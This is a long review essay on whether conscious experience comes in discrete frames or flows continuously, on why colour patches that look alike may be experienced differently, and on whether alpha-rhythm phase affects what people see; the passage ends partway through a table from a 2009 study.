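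Doerig and colleagues don't answer the multiplexing argument separately. They say only that the later arguments against their model rest on the misunderstanding about supervenience or on realism about the qualities of experience, and the multiplexing argument does not obviously depend on either. It has become more pressing since the experiments with lines, in which each stream combined its own offsets. If different objects can have different windows, defenders of the two-stage model need a reason to think that all the objects reach consciousness together.

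### Two or three percepts a second

In Inference, VanRullen accepts that perception updates in discrete steps but thinks that two steps a second is too slow. At that rate, someone watching a film at 24 frames a second would have one percept for every 12 frames and two or three syllables of dialogue. People also tend to decide within about 300 milliseconds of the event that prompts the decision. If they became conscious of the event only after 500 milliseconds, most of their decisions would be based on unconscious processing.

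Herzog and Doerig answer that the film is a problem only if percepts are snapshots. In their model, the visual system processes all 12 pictures unconsciously, and the percept summarises what happened in them. They accept that most quick actions are unconscious. A person who catches a falling plate usually cannot say how or when the movement began. The action becomes part of the next percept, and the person notices then if it went against what they wanted. Herzog and Doerig think free will operates over longer periods, as when a footballer decides to run up the field.

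VanRullen would keep both time scales by adding a third stage. After the unconscious stage, people would have about ten brief experiences a second, but only about two percepts a second would be stable enough to report and reason about. Herzog and Doerig say they cannot rule this out and have some sympathy with it. But they ask why the middle stage should count as conscious, since unconscious processing can also influence what people do.

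## The view that experience is a continuous stream

VanRullen, Herzog and Doerig disagree about how many percepts people have each second, but they agree that percepts come in separate units. Defenders of continuity can accept that the brain takes time to process its input and blends events that occur close together, but they deny that experience is divided into such units.

### The travelling moment

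Allport's travelling moment shows how the brain could blend events without dividing time into frames. Suppose the brightness a person sees at any instant is the average of the light over the last 100 milliseconds. If s(u) is the strength of the light at time u, and W is the length of the window, the brightness at time t is

B(t) = (1/W) × ∫ s(u) du, from u = t − W to u = t

If perception averages light over a sliding window of 100 milliseconds, a lamp brightens gradually when someone switches it on. After 50 milliseconds, light fills half the window, so the lamp looks half as bright as it eventually will. A millisecond later, it reaches 51% of its final brightness. If perception instead came in separate frames of 100 milliseconds, the brightness would change only at the boundary between one frame and the next. Both models blend events over the same length of time, but only the sliding windows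 overlap.

In 1968, Allport found a way to test the difference. He showed observers a set of parallel lines that flashed one after another across an oscilloscope screen in a repeating sequence. When the sequence ran fast enough, observers saw all the lines at once. When it ran slightly slower, a dark band seemed to move through them. The sequence now took a little longer than the interval over which vision combines its input, so one line was always missing.

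Suppose 12 lines appear one after another in a repeating sequence, each for 8 milliseconds, and vision combines 88 milliseconds of input, which is enough for 11 lines. If perception runs in frames, the first frame contains lines 1 to 11 and lacks line 12. The second frame contains line 12 and then lines 1 to 10, so it lacks line 11. The third lacks line 10. The shadow left by the missing line should move backwards and take about a second to cross the screen.

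A travelling window gives the opposite result. When line 11 has just finished, the window contains lines 1 to 11 and lacks line 12. Eight milliseconds later, it contains lines 2 to 12 and lacks line 1. Next it lacks line 2, so the shadow moves forwards with the lines.

Allport's observers saw the shadow move forwards. This is much better evidence than the curves for pairs of flashes, where the two theories differ by only a few percentage points. It counts against non-overlapping frames about as long as the interval of blending. But it doesn't show that the window moves smoothly, because a window that jumped forward 8 milliseconds at a time would produce the same shadow. A defender of the two-stage model could also say that unconscious motion detectors register the shadow's direction before a percept forms.

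White gives most weight to two experiments on visible persistence, the tendency of a brief flash to remain visible after it has ended. In 1971, Robert Efron and David Lee shone repeated flashes on a rotating disk marked with a single line. Observers saw several lines at once because each flash was still visible when the next one came. The number of lines changed steadily with the interval between flashes, but if perception came in frames of a fixed length, it should have changed in steps. Averaging could have hidden these steps, since a 100-millisecond frame would contain sometimes two and sometimes three flashes spaced 40 milliseconds apart. The persistence also varied with the level of illumination, which is harder to explain because the length of a frame would have to change with the lighting.

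In the other experiment, Vincent Di Lollo and Anthony Wilson showed observers 24 dots on a grid of 25 squares and asked which square was empty. The dots came in three flashes, A, B and C. Flash C always began 10 milliseconds after A ended, and the experimenters made A longer by starting it earlier. The longer A lasted, the more often observers wrongly named a square that A had filled, even though lengthening A should not have made A and C less likely to share a frame. Visible persistence explains the increase in errors, because it shrinks as a flash gets longer and disappears for flashes of more than about 100 to 130 milliseconds.

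### Timing finer than a frame

People can also detect changes at rates much faster than most proposed frame rates. The critical flicker fusion threshold is the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Haarlem, O’Connell and colleagues (2024), in *The speed of sight*, measured it in 88 people aged 18 to 35 using a small white light. Thresholds averaged just under 50 flashes a second and ranged from 34 to 61, so some people could see flicker in a light that looked steady to others.

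Forty-nine of the participants took the test three times. About 80% of the variation in the results came from stable differences between people. These differences need not mean that people have different frame rates, since each person's threshold also depends on the light's brightness, colour, size and distance.

One result of the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that perception comes in 100-millisecond frames. Participants turned a dial to make the light flash faster, in steps of one flash per second, until it looked steady. If people experienced only the total light in each frame, they should have stopped at ten flashes per second, because at that rate every frame contains the same amount of light. On average they stopped at about 47, and nobody stopped below 20.

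The same result also counts against a single moving window of 100 milliseconds, because the average over such a window would stay constant. To explain why flicker disappears at 47 flashes a second, the window would have to be only about 21 milliseconds long. Defenders of continuity therefore need different windows for different tasks.

The nineteenth-century physiologist Sigmund Exner reported that he could tell two clicks from one when they were only 2 milliseconds apart. Susan Pockett repeated the test with modern equipment in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)*, her listeners could tell a pair of clicks 2 milliseconds apart from a single click, but they heard two distinct sounds only when the gap reached 10 to 20 milliseconds. At the shortest gaps, they may have noticed a difference in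 sound quality without hearing one click follow another.

Other studies report that people can see, hear or feel that two events less than 6 milliseconds apart are not simultaneous. If perception ran in frames of 140 milliseconds, two events 10 milliseconds apart would fall in different frames only 7% of the time. White concludes that such frames can't be intervals within which everything seems simultaneous.

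### Timing as part of the content

However, people's ability to detect tiny differences in timing does not rule out every theory that experience comes in discrete frames, because the brain can measure timing before a person becomes conscious of anything. When a sound reaches one ear a few millionths of a second before the other, the listener hears one sound coming from one side, rather than two sounds in succession. The brain has used the time difference to locate the sound.

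In the two-stage model, unconscious detectors similarly turn duration and motion into parts of a percept. Allport himself saw no reason why grouping input into chunks must destroy all information about order within a chunk. White suggests that anyone who wants to keep frames should define them by how often experience updates. Each frame would then stay the same until the next update, but could contain information about order, duration and change. In *The perceived present* (2020), White develops the related idea that perceptual information carries markers such as "this came before that" or "this lasted 50 milliseconds".

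This definition makes frames compatible with the evidence of fine timing, but it also removes one of the main arguments for them. If the brain can record timing more finely than it updates experience, a threshold for judging order doesn't measure the length of a frame. Pöppel relied on such thresholds for his 30-millisecond system states. His figure was already uncertain because the threshold depends on the score an experimenter chooses, as a just-noticeable difference does. In a 1961 study by Ira Hirsh and Carl Sherrick, people needed a gap of 20 milliseconds to judge order correctly 75% of the time, but would have needed 40 to score 90%.

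Efron looked for units in experienced duration. If experiences consist of equal, whole units, a person should experience only durations that are multiples of the unit. He found that all stimuli shorter than about 120 to 130 milliseconds produced perceptions of the same minimum length. Above that, perceived duration increased smoothly. This is evidence against experiences made of equal units, but not against a percept that represents duration as a value, since that value could vary smoothly.

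### What a common frame would need

White's review shows how much the timing of perception varies from one task to another. The table gives some of his figures.

| Task | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Judging the order of two tones of different pitch | 31 ms |
| Judging the order of two identical visual stimuli in different places | 47 ms |
| Judging the order of two clicks, one in each ear | 58 ms |
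| Judging the order of two colours in the same place | 107 ms |
| Combining input to see motion | 80–130 ms |
| Combining light to judge the brightness of a flash | up to about 150 ms, or 300 ms for dim light |
| Combining sound to judge loudness | more than 200 ms in some conditions |

If a frame is an interval within which everything seems simultaneous, no single frame could produce all these figures. Separate frames for separate senses would cause problems too. If visual frames lasted 100 milliseconds and auditory frames lasted 70, their boundaries would coincide only once every 700 milliseconds. A sound would often span two visual frames, and the brain would need a way to assign it to one of them.

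The brain also processes some visual features faster than others, with colour about 80 milliseconds ahead of motion. When an object's features alternate rapidly, people can see a colour together with an orientation that never accompanied it on the screen. If perception came in common frames longer than 80 milliseconds, the brain could realign the features within each frame, but apparently it doesn't.

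However, White himself points out that an interval over which the brain combines input is not the same as a unit of experience. Processes with different windows could all pass their results to a later stage that updates everything together, so the variety of windows does not rule out a common frame. It does mean that researchers can't find the length of such a frame by measuring one window.

White finds other problems with a stage that updates everything together. A result that arrives 1 millisecond after an update would have to wait almost a whole frame before entering experience. The brain would have to store it until then, and a frame theorist would have to explain why the same information is unconscious in the store but conscious in the frame. Herzog and colleagues have an answer to this, because they think a percept arises only when processing settles into a stable state. Each frame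 would also need some information about the one before, or people would experience a series of isolated moments. White doubts that frames connected in this way would still be discrete.

White also warns that apparent units can come from how researchers analyse their data. In 1974, the psychologist Pieter Vroon generated 1,200 random values and sorted them into bins 30 milliseconds wide. Strong peaks appeared at about 45 and 90 milliseconds, although the values contained no real rhythm. White tested a theory that the brain times its activity in multiples of 4.57 milliseconds. Of 81 published thresholds, 15 (18.5%) came close to such a multiple, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

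White thinks that a frame for all of perception, or even for a whole sense, is very unlikely, but he does not claim to have disproved frames. He thinks frames limited to particular processes would be harder to rule out. He is not sure what evidence could show that frames exist. His best suggestion comes from a study that cut films into segments and scrambled their order. Viewers found the films much harder to follow when the scrambling extended over more than about 2 to 3 seconds. An experimenter could scramble input over 30 to 200 milliseconds and look for a similar jump in difficulty. But a sliding window of fixed length could also produce that jump, and the experiment would measure how well people process the input, not whether their experience comes in units.

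### From discrete processing to discrete experience

Even if researchers found a brain process that clearly works in steps, experience itself need not be discrete, because the process might operate before experience arises. A percept could remain in place continuously while the brain checks for changes at intervals, just as a departures board stays readable between updates. White thinks that periodic attention may do no more than make these checks. Hoerl still treats it as an open question how discrete units of processing fit with the apparent continuity of experience.

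The inference is stronger if experience depends directly on the discrete process. If that process stays in exactly the same state for 100 milliseconds, supervenience implies that experience can't change during that time either. The vehicle would then have a temporal grain, although it could still represent a ball moving smoothly.

There might even be gaps between the states, with no experience at all. A person couldn't notice a gap while it was happening, because noticing requires consciousness. They could learn of it afterwards only if the next state represented an interruption. If the next state represented the ball as continuing along its path, the person would have no sign that anything was missing.

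White argues that a series of static frames should look jerky, much as the world did to a patient with akinetopsia, a loss of motion vision after brain damage. When she poured tea, the liquid looked frozen, and people in a room were suddenly here or there without her seeing them move. If ordinary perception consisted of still pictures, it should be a faster version of what she described. This is a good objection to frames that contain only positions, but a weaker one to frames that also represent motion, because she may have lost motion information that other people's frames would still contain.

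### Dainton on the connection between phases

The philosopher Barry Dainton argues in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000) that experience is continuous in a stronger sense: people directly experience each phase of consciousness flowing into the next. He calls the relation between experiences that someone has together "co-consciousness", and he thinks it connects successive experiences over short periods as well as simultaneous ones.

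If experience came in separate blocks of two notes, a listener played the notes C, D, E and F might hear C give way to D in one block and E give way to F in the next, but no block would contain the change from D to E. That change should then seem different from the others, and it doesn't. Dainton proposes that the stretches of experience overlap. The listener experiences C with D, and D with E, and both stretches share a single experience of D, so the listener hears D only once. C and E need not be experienced together (be "co-conscious"), because D connects them.

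The argument is persuasive against isolated blocks. But separate units could also explain the change from D to E if each contained information about the recent past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* entry describes such a view, held by the philosopher Geoff Lee. He thinks experiences are brief "atoms" with no smaller experiences as parts, although each presents a period longer than it lasts. He argues that information about earlier events can affect thought only if the brain still holds a trace of them when later events occur. Dainton's supporters can reply that the brain may also use processes that are spread out in time.

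Dainton's argument from overlap supports continuity in the sense of unbroken connection, but it leaves open whether the stream is infinitely divisible or has a smallest part. The experience of D could connect C to E even if it were the shortest possible experience of a note.

### Dennett on gaps

Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the stream of consciousness is full of gaps, and that this is striking because it seems continuous. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, but people don't see a hole there. Their eyes also jump several times a second and take in little during each jump, yet the scene doesn't seem to go dark.

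Dennett disagrees with the common explanation that the brain fills in what is missing. He thinks it usually has no need to, because filling in would be necessary only if some later process was set up to receive information from the gap and detected that none had come. He gives the example of a room whose wallpaper has hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. Visitors seem to see at once that all the portraits are the same, although they can see only a few in detail at a time. In Dennett's view, the brain concludes that the rest are Marilyns too, without filling in their details.

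This explains very well why people would fail to notice gaps in experience, but it is less clear that it shows such gaps exist. An existing percept could last through a pause in the information from the eyes, so visual experience need not pause too. Even if visual experience did stop during an eye movement, the person might go on hearing music and feeling the floor.

### Chuard on successions of brief experiences

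The philosopher Philippe Chuard argues that a stream of consciousness may consist only of very brief experiences, one after another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) places him among philosophers who accept that people seem to perceive change but deny that people perceive it directly. In *Experiential parts*, Chuard gives the example of someone who watches an accident. The accident is a succession of brief events, and the witness seems to see each one as it happens, so it is natural to think that the experience has successive parts too.

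In his view, such a succession could seem continuous because its parts are too short, too close together and too similar to their neighbours for people to pick out. A row of dots can look like a line for the same reason. This can happen because people miss the gaps, even if they don't see the line as having no gaps.

The usual reply is James's remark that a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession. *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts* (2011) uses this remark against philosophers who, like Dainton, think that experience extends through time. They think that hearing D follow C differs from merely hearing C and then hearing D, but also that the whole experience consists of parts spread over time, so they must explain what else it contains. Dainton's answer is co-consciousness, which he treats as basic. *Experiential holism in time* argues that the main reasons for thinking that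 the whole experience is more fundamental than its parts are compatible with Chuard's view too.

Chuard still has to explain why some changes look different from others. Someone watching a clock can see the second hand moving, but can only work out that the hour hand has moved. If people never perceive motion, it is hard to say what this difference is. *On the view that we cannot perceive movement and change* (2017) calls it puzzling that philosophers describe the snapshot view as intuitive, even though the view's central claim goes against common sense.

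Other philosophers have tried to explain how a snapshot could include an impression of motion. When people watch a waterfall for a while and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to flow upwards without getting any higher. Robin Le Poidevin and Simon Prosser suggest that the brain has a mechanism that creates an impression of motion without any change of position, so even a very brief experience could seem dynamic. Critics reply that the rocks still seem to flow for some length of time. They also doubt that there is a similar mechanism for hearing a melody or feeling a pain grow.

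### What introspection can settle

Introspection is good evidence of how experience seems. It can rule out a theory that predicts obvious jerks in normal conditions, because people would report them, as the patient with akinetopsia did. It can also reveal a difference to explain between seeing a clock's second hand move and working out that the hour hand has moved.

Introspection is much less useful for finding small units or short gaps. Dainton and Chuard agree that experience seems continuous, and each explains why. If the units are too brief to notice, introspecting more carefully won't help, so failing to find gaps doesn't show that there are none.

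Introspection may not reveal the timing of experiences. Michael Tye points out that when he sees a red flash and then a green one, he experiences the flashes as successive, but not his experiences of them. He suggests that a whole period of consciousness may be a single experience. *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* considers the possibility that people have no introspective access to how long their experiences last. If so, someone who sees a movement that seems to last a second can't tell by introspection whether the experience of it lasted a second or a tenth of a second, or whether it came in several parts.

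Philosophers disagree about what to do when introspection conflicts with science. Dainton thinks a conflict may show where the science needs revision, while Lee gives more weight to how the brain processes information about time. Integrated information theory illustrates how difficult it is to combine introspection with science. Its supporters start from the features of experience they consider essential and ask what physical systems could have them. In 2015, Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch used the theory to argue that the apparent stream is a succession of snapshots, each covering roughly a hundred milliseconds. Critics who start from the same kind of introspective evidence want to add continuity through time to the theory's list of essential features.

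## Whether stimuli that look alike are experienced alike

When people introspect, they may miss small differences in the quality of their experience as easily as short gaps in time. A row of similar colours shows that two samples can look the same even when a person's experiences of them differ, though people naturally assume that those experiences are alike.

### Eleven patches from red to orange

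Eleven colour patches could be arranged in a row from red (patch 1) to orange (patch 11), with each patch differing from the next by half a just-noticeable difference (JND). Someone who compared two neighbours would see no difference between them. But the ends of the row would be five JNDs apart, and anyone with normal colour vision could see that patch 1 is redder than patch 11.

Let q(1) be the quality that a person experiences when looking at patch 1, q(2) the quality for patch 2, and so on. If two patches look the same only when the person experiences the same quality, then

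q(1) = q(2), q(2) = q(3), … , q(10) = q(11)

It follows that q(1) = q(11). But the end patches look different, so q(1) and q(11) can't be the same.

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. Being the same age as someone is transitive, but living next door to someone is not. Having the same quality must be transitive, because it is a form of identity. Farkas, in *Indiscriminability and sameness of appearance*, uses a relation of this kind when she says that two experiences "fit" if they involve the same phenomenal properties. But looking the same, as people judge it, does not seem to be transitive.

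Chuard and Corry write in *Looks Non-transitive!* that this has been the orthodox view at least since Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951). David Armstrong and Michael Dummett later used it to argue against sense data, inner objects that supposedly have exactly the qualities that things appear to have. If looking at a patch meant being aware of a sense datum, each of the eleven sense data would have to match the next, yet the first and last would have to differ.

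Goodman kept experienced qualities but proposed a stricter test, under which two qualities are the same only if they match exactly the same things. Suppose a person sees no difference between patches up to two places apart, but does between patches three places apart. Patch 4 then matches patch 2 but not patch 1, so patches 1 and 2 have different qualities even though they match each other. By the same reasoning, all eleven qualities are different. Dummett objected that this test doesn't identify anything people would normally call an experienced quality. He imagined someone whose vision was so coarse that they could tell only four positions apart. Under Goodman's test, this person would have infinitely many experienced positions.

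The puzzle needs only three patches, because any such row contains a chain of three, as Speaks (2009) notes in *Intentionalism and phenomenal continua*. If patch 4 is the first that looks different from patch 1, then patch 1 matches patch 3 and patch 3 matches patch 4, but patch 1 doesn't match patch 4. Speaks finds it much less obvious that three experiences could be related like this.

### Differences that nobody notices

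The simplest solution is that some neighbouring patches do produce different experiences, but people fail to notice. In *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, Graff (1997), who later published as Delia Graff Fara, describes a friend who asks whether she looks different. You may see no change until she tells you that she has lightened her hair, and then realise that it does look lighter than it did yesterday. Graff argues that the hair looked different all along and that your failure was cognitive rather than visual. She says the same about a clock's hour hand. After five minutes, people suddenly realise that it has moved, which is more like forming a belief than seeing a sudden change.

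Her examples involve comparisons with the past, though. The patches are side by side, and the viewer can look for as long as they like, so inattention or a poor memory can't easily explain why they see no difference.

Forced choices give this explanation some support. By the earlier calculation, an observer asked which of two neighbouring patches is redder should be right about 63% of the time. If those answers depend on how the patches look, the patches must look different on at least some trials. But unconscious processing could also produce correct guesses. An experimenter could test this by asking observers how confident they are in each answer. If they are more confident when they are right, they probably have some access to the difference, but if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, unconscious processing becomes more plausible.

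Unnoticed differences between stimuli don't show whether experience has smallest steps or varies continuously. The puzzle is resolved if even one pair of neighbouring patches produces different experiences. A person might therefore experience eleven evenly spaced shades, or only two, with a switch between patches 6 and 7.

### Looks that depend on the neighbouring patch

The philosopher Diana Raffman argues that a patch may not look the same in every comparison. Patch 2 might look one way beside patch 1 and slightly different beside patch 3. Patches 1 and 3 would then match different looks of patch 2, so q(1) = q(3) would not follow. Frank Jackson gave a similar answer. Graff compares the mistake to reasoning about people's heights from comparisons made in different years, when they may have grown in between.

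Raffman also compares a patch on the border between red and orange to the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal. The way the patch looks can switch when the viewer's judgement does, although in a more basic sense it still looks the same.

This answer requires quite large shifts in how a patch looks. If every pair of neighbours matches and the ends still look five JNDs apart, shifts in the nine patches between them must account for the whole difference. Each of the nine must look redder beside its redder neighbour than beside its more orange one, by an average of 0.56 JND, which is slightly more than the physical difference between neighbours.

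Raffman's answer requires neighbouring patches to make each other look more alike, but a well-known effect of surroundings on colour does the opposite. Chuard and Corry describe a uniform grey strip with a lighter strip on its left and a darker one on its right. The left side of the middle strip looks darker than the right side, so each side looks less like its neighbour. Neighbouring patches could still look more alike when the differences between them are very small. To test this, an experimenter could show observers patch 2 beside patch 1 on some trials and beside patch 3 on others, and have them adjust a separate patch on a plain background to match patch 2. If Raffman is right, the average setting should be more orange when patch 3 is present. A few hundred settings for each neighbour should reveal a shift of half a JND.

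The answer is less convincing when someone sees all eleven patches at once, because each patch then has only one set of surroundings. Jackson accepted that looking the same would not be transitive if every neighbouring pair matched at a single moment and the ends did not, but he said such a case was logically impossible. A defender of Raffman could say that the patches' looks change as the viewer's attention moves from pair to pair. An experimenter could prevent this by flashing the whole row briefly and naming the pair to compare only afterwards.

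Shifting looks are compatible with both smooth and stepped experience. Papineau's theory that people detect differences directly is more specific, because it limits how many different responses people can have to a single patch. The whole row could fit inside one colour category of average size on his theory. Patches 1 and 11 would then look different only when seen together.

### Fara's case against chains of matching patches

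Graff states the puzzle using the word "red". Patch 1 looks red. If two patches look the same and one looks red, so does the other. Since each patch in the row looks the same as the next, patch 11 must also look red, but it looks orange. Graff's own solution is to deny that such rows exist.

This resembles the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains does. People can learn to give up the claim about heaps, which concerns things that are only nearly the same. But the claim about red concerns patches that look exactly the same, and Graff considers it a truism. In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), she defends it by arguing that looking the same is transitive. If she is right, any row whose ends look different contains at least one pair of neighbours that look different.

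Chuard and Corry reply that her truism doesn't rule out all failures of transitivity. Suppose patch 5 matches patch 6 and patch 6 matches patch 7, but patch 5 doesn't match patch 7. All three can still look red, so the truism still holds. But this works only because "red" covers many shades. If the description is "looks exactly the same colour as patch 5 looks", the contradiction may return. Chuard and Corry admit this, though they think there are ways to resist the conclusion.

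Graff also offers an argument based on Dummett's observer with coarse vision, who can't distinguish the positions of clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. Suppose three transparent hands, colored red, yellow and blue, point to twelve, two and four o'clock. The yellow hand should look as if it is in the same place as the red hand, making orange, and in the same place as the blue hand, making green. It would therefore have to seem to be in two places at once, so Graff concludes that no such observer could exist. If normal vision worked the same way but with a much smaller angle, people with normal vision couldn't exist either.

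This argument assumes that people who see no difference in position see the hands as exactly overlapping. But they might just fail to see which hand is further round. Graff extends the argument to colour by imagining that each patch slides up and down on its own track. An observer should be able to follow an instruction to arrange the patches so that two look level if and only if they look the same colour. If looking level were transitive and looking the same colour were not, the observer would fail. But that may only show that nobody can always follow the instruction.

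### A spectrum of narrow stripes

Graff points out that a colour spectrum can seem to change continuously without narrow strips of it looking uniform or neighbouring strips looking the same. Continuity requires only that for any amount of colour change, however small, there is a width within which the colour changes by less than that amount. A strip can meet this condition even if its colour changes at every point. People may think that chains of matching patches exist because they wrongly infer from the spectrum's apparent continuity that any narrow enough strip looks uniform and matches its neighbours.

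In 1975 the philosopher Crispin Wright argued that people would need infinite powers of discrimination if no strip of the spectrum looked uniform to them. Graff agrees, provided that the spectrum looks continuous, but she isn't sure it does. It might look like a million very narrow stripes, each slightly different from the next. Similarly, someone watching a cursor on a computer screen may be unable to tell whether it appears to jump between positions or to slide very quickly and then pause.

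For Graff, therefore, experienced colour has smallest steps if people's powers of discrimination are finite, but could vary continuously if they are infinite. She finds it sensible to think they are finite. If they are, some pairs in the row of eleven should be easier to tell apart than others, because a step falls between them, but noise would hide this unless the steps were wide.

De Clercq and Horsten (2004), in *Perceptual Indiscriminability*, reply that Graff misunderstood what Wright meant by a continuum. They hold that unnoticeable changes can add up to a noticeable one precisely because our powers of discrimination are finite. This describes the eleven patches well, but Graff can accept it. She denies only that a patch must look exactly the same after an unnoticeable change.

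Chuard and Corry suggest a stronger principle, that a small enough change in an object can't cause any change in experience through normal perception. If this is true for half a JND, replacing patch 1 with patch 2 leaves the viewer's experience unchanged, and so does each later replacement. But then the experience of patch 11 should be the same as the experience of patch 1. The principle also fits poorly with a score of 63% for neighbouring patches, unless people reach that score without relying on experience.

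A different answer would be available if a single patch slowly changed from red to orange. Phillips, in *Indiscriminability and experience of change*, argues that Graff's puzzle about change arises only on a "zoetrope conception" of experience, named after a spinning drum of still pictures. On this view, an experience of change consists of very brief experiences, none of which presents any change. If an experience can present change over a longer period, people may see a patch changing steadily even though they can't perceive the tiny changes within that period. This answer doesn't apply to the row of eleven, because nothing in it changes.

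### How an experience with steps could seem smooth

Andrew Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that if a spectrum looked like a million stripes, people with perfect introspection could still fail to notice the borders between them.

Suppose a person can experience only six shades between red and orange. A strip that changes gradually from red to orange produces all six in order, at neighbouring places in the visual field. Lee calls such an experience contiguous. It changes in steps but skips no shade. It would have a gap if the second shade appeared right next to the fourth. Lee proposes that an experience is smooth when it includes every intermediate quality at the intermediate places. To notice a gap, a person must be sensitive to something that could fill it, and this person can experience no shade between two neighbouring ones.

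His definition relies on places being immediate neighbours, which is possible only if experienced space also has smallest units, because in a continuous space there is always another place between any two. So his model of a smooth spectrum requires grain in space as well as in quality. He doesn't work out the mixed case, in which colours come in steps but space is continuous.

Lee also thinks introspection may favour steps, because people can distinguish only a finite number of qualities within an experience. If a smooth spectrum contained infinitely many, they could introspect 0% of them. This should worry anyone who thinks introspection reveals nearly everything about experience, but not someone who accepts that it misses a lot. But Lee concludes that introspection leaves the question open.

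### Matching as a matter of probability

If noise affects experience itself, as Benj Hellie holds, patches 1 and 2 may look nearly identical on a single viewing even though they look different on average.

This explains why neighbouring patches seem to match. Suppose an observer says "same" unless the internal values for two patches differ by more than about 2.2 JNDs (an invented cut-off). The table compares this task with one in which the observer must pick the redder patch.

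| Patches compared | Difference | Says "same" | Picks the redder patch correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of patch 1 | none | 87% | – |
| 1 and 2 | half a JND | 84% | 63% |
| 1 and 3 | 1 JND | 78% | 75% |
| 1 and 5 | 2 JNDs | 56% | 91% |
| 1 and 11 | 5 JNDs | 3% | over 99.9% |

The observer calls neighbouring patches "same" almost as often as identical ones. Showing that the two cases differ would take thousands of such judgements, but only a few hundred forced choices.

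On this account, "looks the same" means that any difference is too small for the observer to report. That relation isn't transitive, because small differences add up. Having exactly the same experienced quality is transitive, but neighbouring patches that look the same may differ in that quality. The account is compatible with experience varying continuously or in fine steps.

Unlike the view that people overlook fixed differences, it implies that patch 2 sometimes looks redder than patch 1. But as with the grey patches, the scores can't show whether noise affects the experience or only the judgement.

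### Experiences as regions

Even without noise, an experience of colour might not specify an exact shade. Lee (2021), in *Modeling Mental Qualities*, explains the difference between noise and imprecision with two imaginary people who look at the same scarlet sample ten times. Achilles sees an exact shade every time, but the shade varies. Zagreus, who has only peripheral vision, sees the sample the same way every time, but only as red. Lee compares noise to the scatter of bullet holes on a target and imprecision to the size of each hole.

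Lee represents each experience as a region in a space where similar colours are close together. The less precise the experience, the larger the region. He measures how much two regions overlap by dividing the size of the part they share by their average size:

overlap(A, B) = size of shared part / average size of A and B

Suppose the experience of each patch in the row covers a region 2.5 JNDs wide, centred on the patch's colour (again an invented figure). Neighbours then have an overlap of 0.8, patches 1 and 3 have an overlap of 0.6, and patches 1 and 6 have none. The regions for patches 1 and 2 are not identical, so the patches look different. But because the regions overlap, the viewer can't be sure from experience alone that the colours differ. Lee calls such colours weakly discriminable, and calls colours strongly discriminable if their regions don't overlap. Overlap isn't transitive,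 so the ends of the row can be strongly discriminable even though no two neighbours are.

He also gives a rough formula for how likely someone is to judge that A matches B and B matches C, but that A doesn't match C:

p(A, B, C) ≃ overlap(A, B) × overlap(B, C) × (1 − overlap(A, C))

For patches 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.26. For patches 1, 3 and 5 it gives 0.29, and for patches 1, 6 and 11 it gives zero. Lee says the real probabilities might only rise and fall with these values without equalling them, since noise and other factors also affect judgements.

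Lee's measure of "discriminatory grain" is the largest number of regions that fit into a space without overlapping. In the row of eleven patches, that number is three (the regions for patches 1, 6 and 11), if regions that only touch count as separate. So a person could have eleven different experiences but a discriminatory grain of only three. This number doesn't measure quality grain, because it would be the same whether the regions shifted smoothly from patch to patch or moved in small jumps. Lee prefers a continuous space partly because the mathematics is simpler, and he allows that its points may be idealisations that match no actual experience.

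Lee suggests estimating the size of a region by asking people to compare a colour seen directly with colours in peripheral vision. The more often they fail to tell two colours apart, the more the regions probably overlap. But noise would also make people fail to tell colours apart. If the noise varied independently between comparisons, the observer in the table, who has no regions, would match patch 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but not 1 with 3 about 16% of the time.

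In a test closer to the story of Achilles and Zagreus, an experimenter would flash a single patch at the edge of vision and ask people to mark, on a colour chart, every shade it might have been. Someone like Achilles would mark a narrow range that moved from trial to trial, while someone like Zagreus would mark the same wide range each time. Fading memory could also widen the range, so the experimenter would need to repeat the test with patches at the centre of vision.

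## Whether the phase of a brain rhythm decides what is seen

People sometimes see a faint flash and sometimes miss an identical one. Random noise would explain this, but some of the variation might follow the brain's rhythms. If perception runs in frames, a flash could be easier or harder to see depending on when it arrives in the rhythm's cycle.

The phase of a rhythm is its position in the cycle at a given moment, measured in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. An alpha rhythm of 10 cycles a second goes from its peak (0 degrees) to its trough (180 degrees) in 50 milliseconds. Power, the strength of the rhythm, usually changes more slowly, over several cycles.

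Frames could make detection depend on phase in two ways. The brain might take in light during only part of each cycle, as a film camera does, and miss a flash that comes during the rest. Or it might take in light all the time, but the boundary between two frames might split its response to a flash. If the response lasts 40 milliseconds and a frame lasts 100, this would happen to 40% of flashes. When such a flash is barely visible, each part of the split response might be too small for the person to notice the flash.

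An effect of phase on detection would not establish that perception comes in discrete frames, because rhythmic sampling can produce the same effect without them. But little or no effect would count against the idea that perception works like a camera shutter.

### Two studies from 2009

Two studies published in 2009 prompted most of the later research. In *To See or Not to See*, Mathewson, Gratton and colleagues flashed a dark grey disk for 12 milliseconds and followed it with a ring that made the disk hard to see. Participants reported whether they had seen the disk. The team tested 18 people but excluded six who saw nearly all the disks or nearly none, and one who reported a disk on 85% of the trials that had no disk. The other eleven detected 70% of the disks followed by a ring.

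The researchers divided these trials by the strength and phase of the alpha rhythm (10 cycles a second) just before the disk appeared. Phase mattered only when the rhythm was strong. They proposed that the alpha rhythm suppresses the visual cortex in pulses ("pulsed inhibition"), so a weak rhythm has little effect at any phase. The table compares the effect of phase with other differences in the same experiment.

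| Comparison | Disks detected |
|---|---|
| Better and worse half of the cycle, strong rhythm | 71% and 67% |
| The same halves, weak rhythm | 73% and 73% |
| First and last trial of a block | 80% and 63% |
| After detecting the previous disk and after missing it | 77% and 53% |

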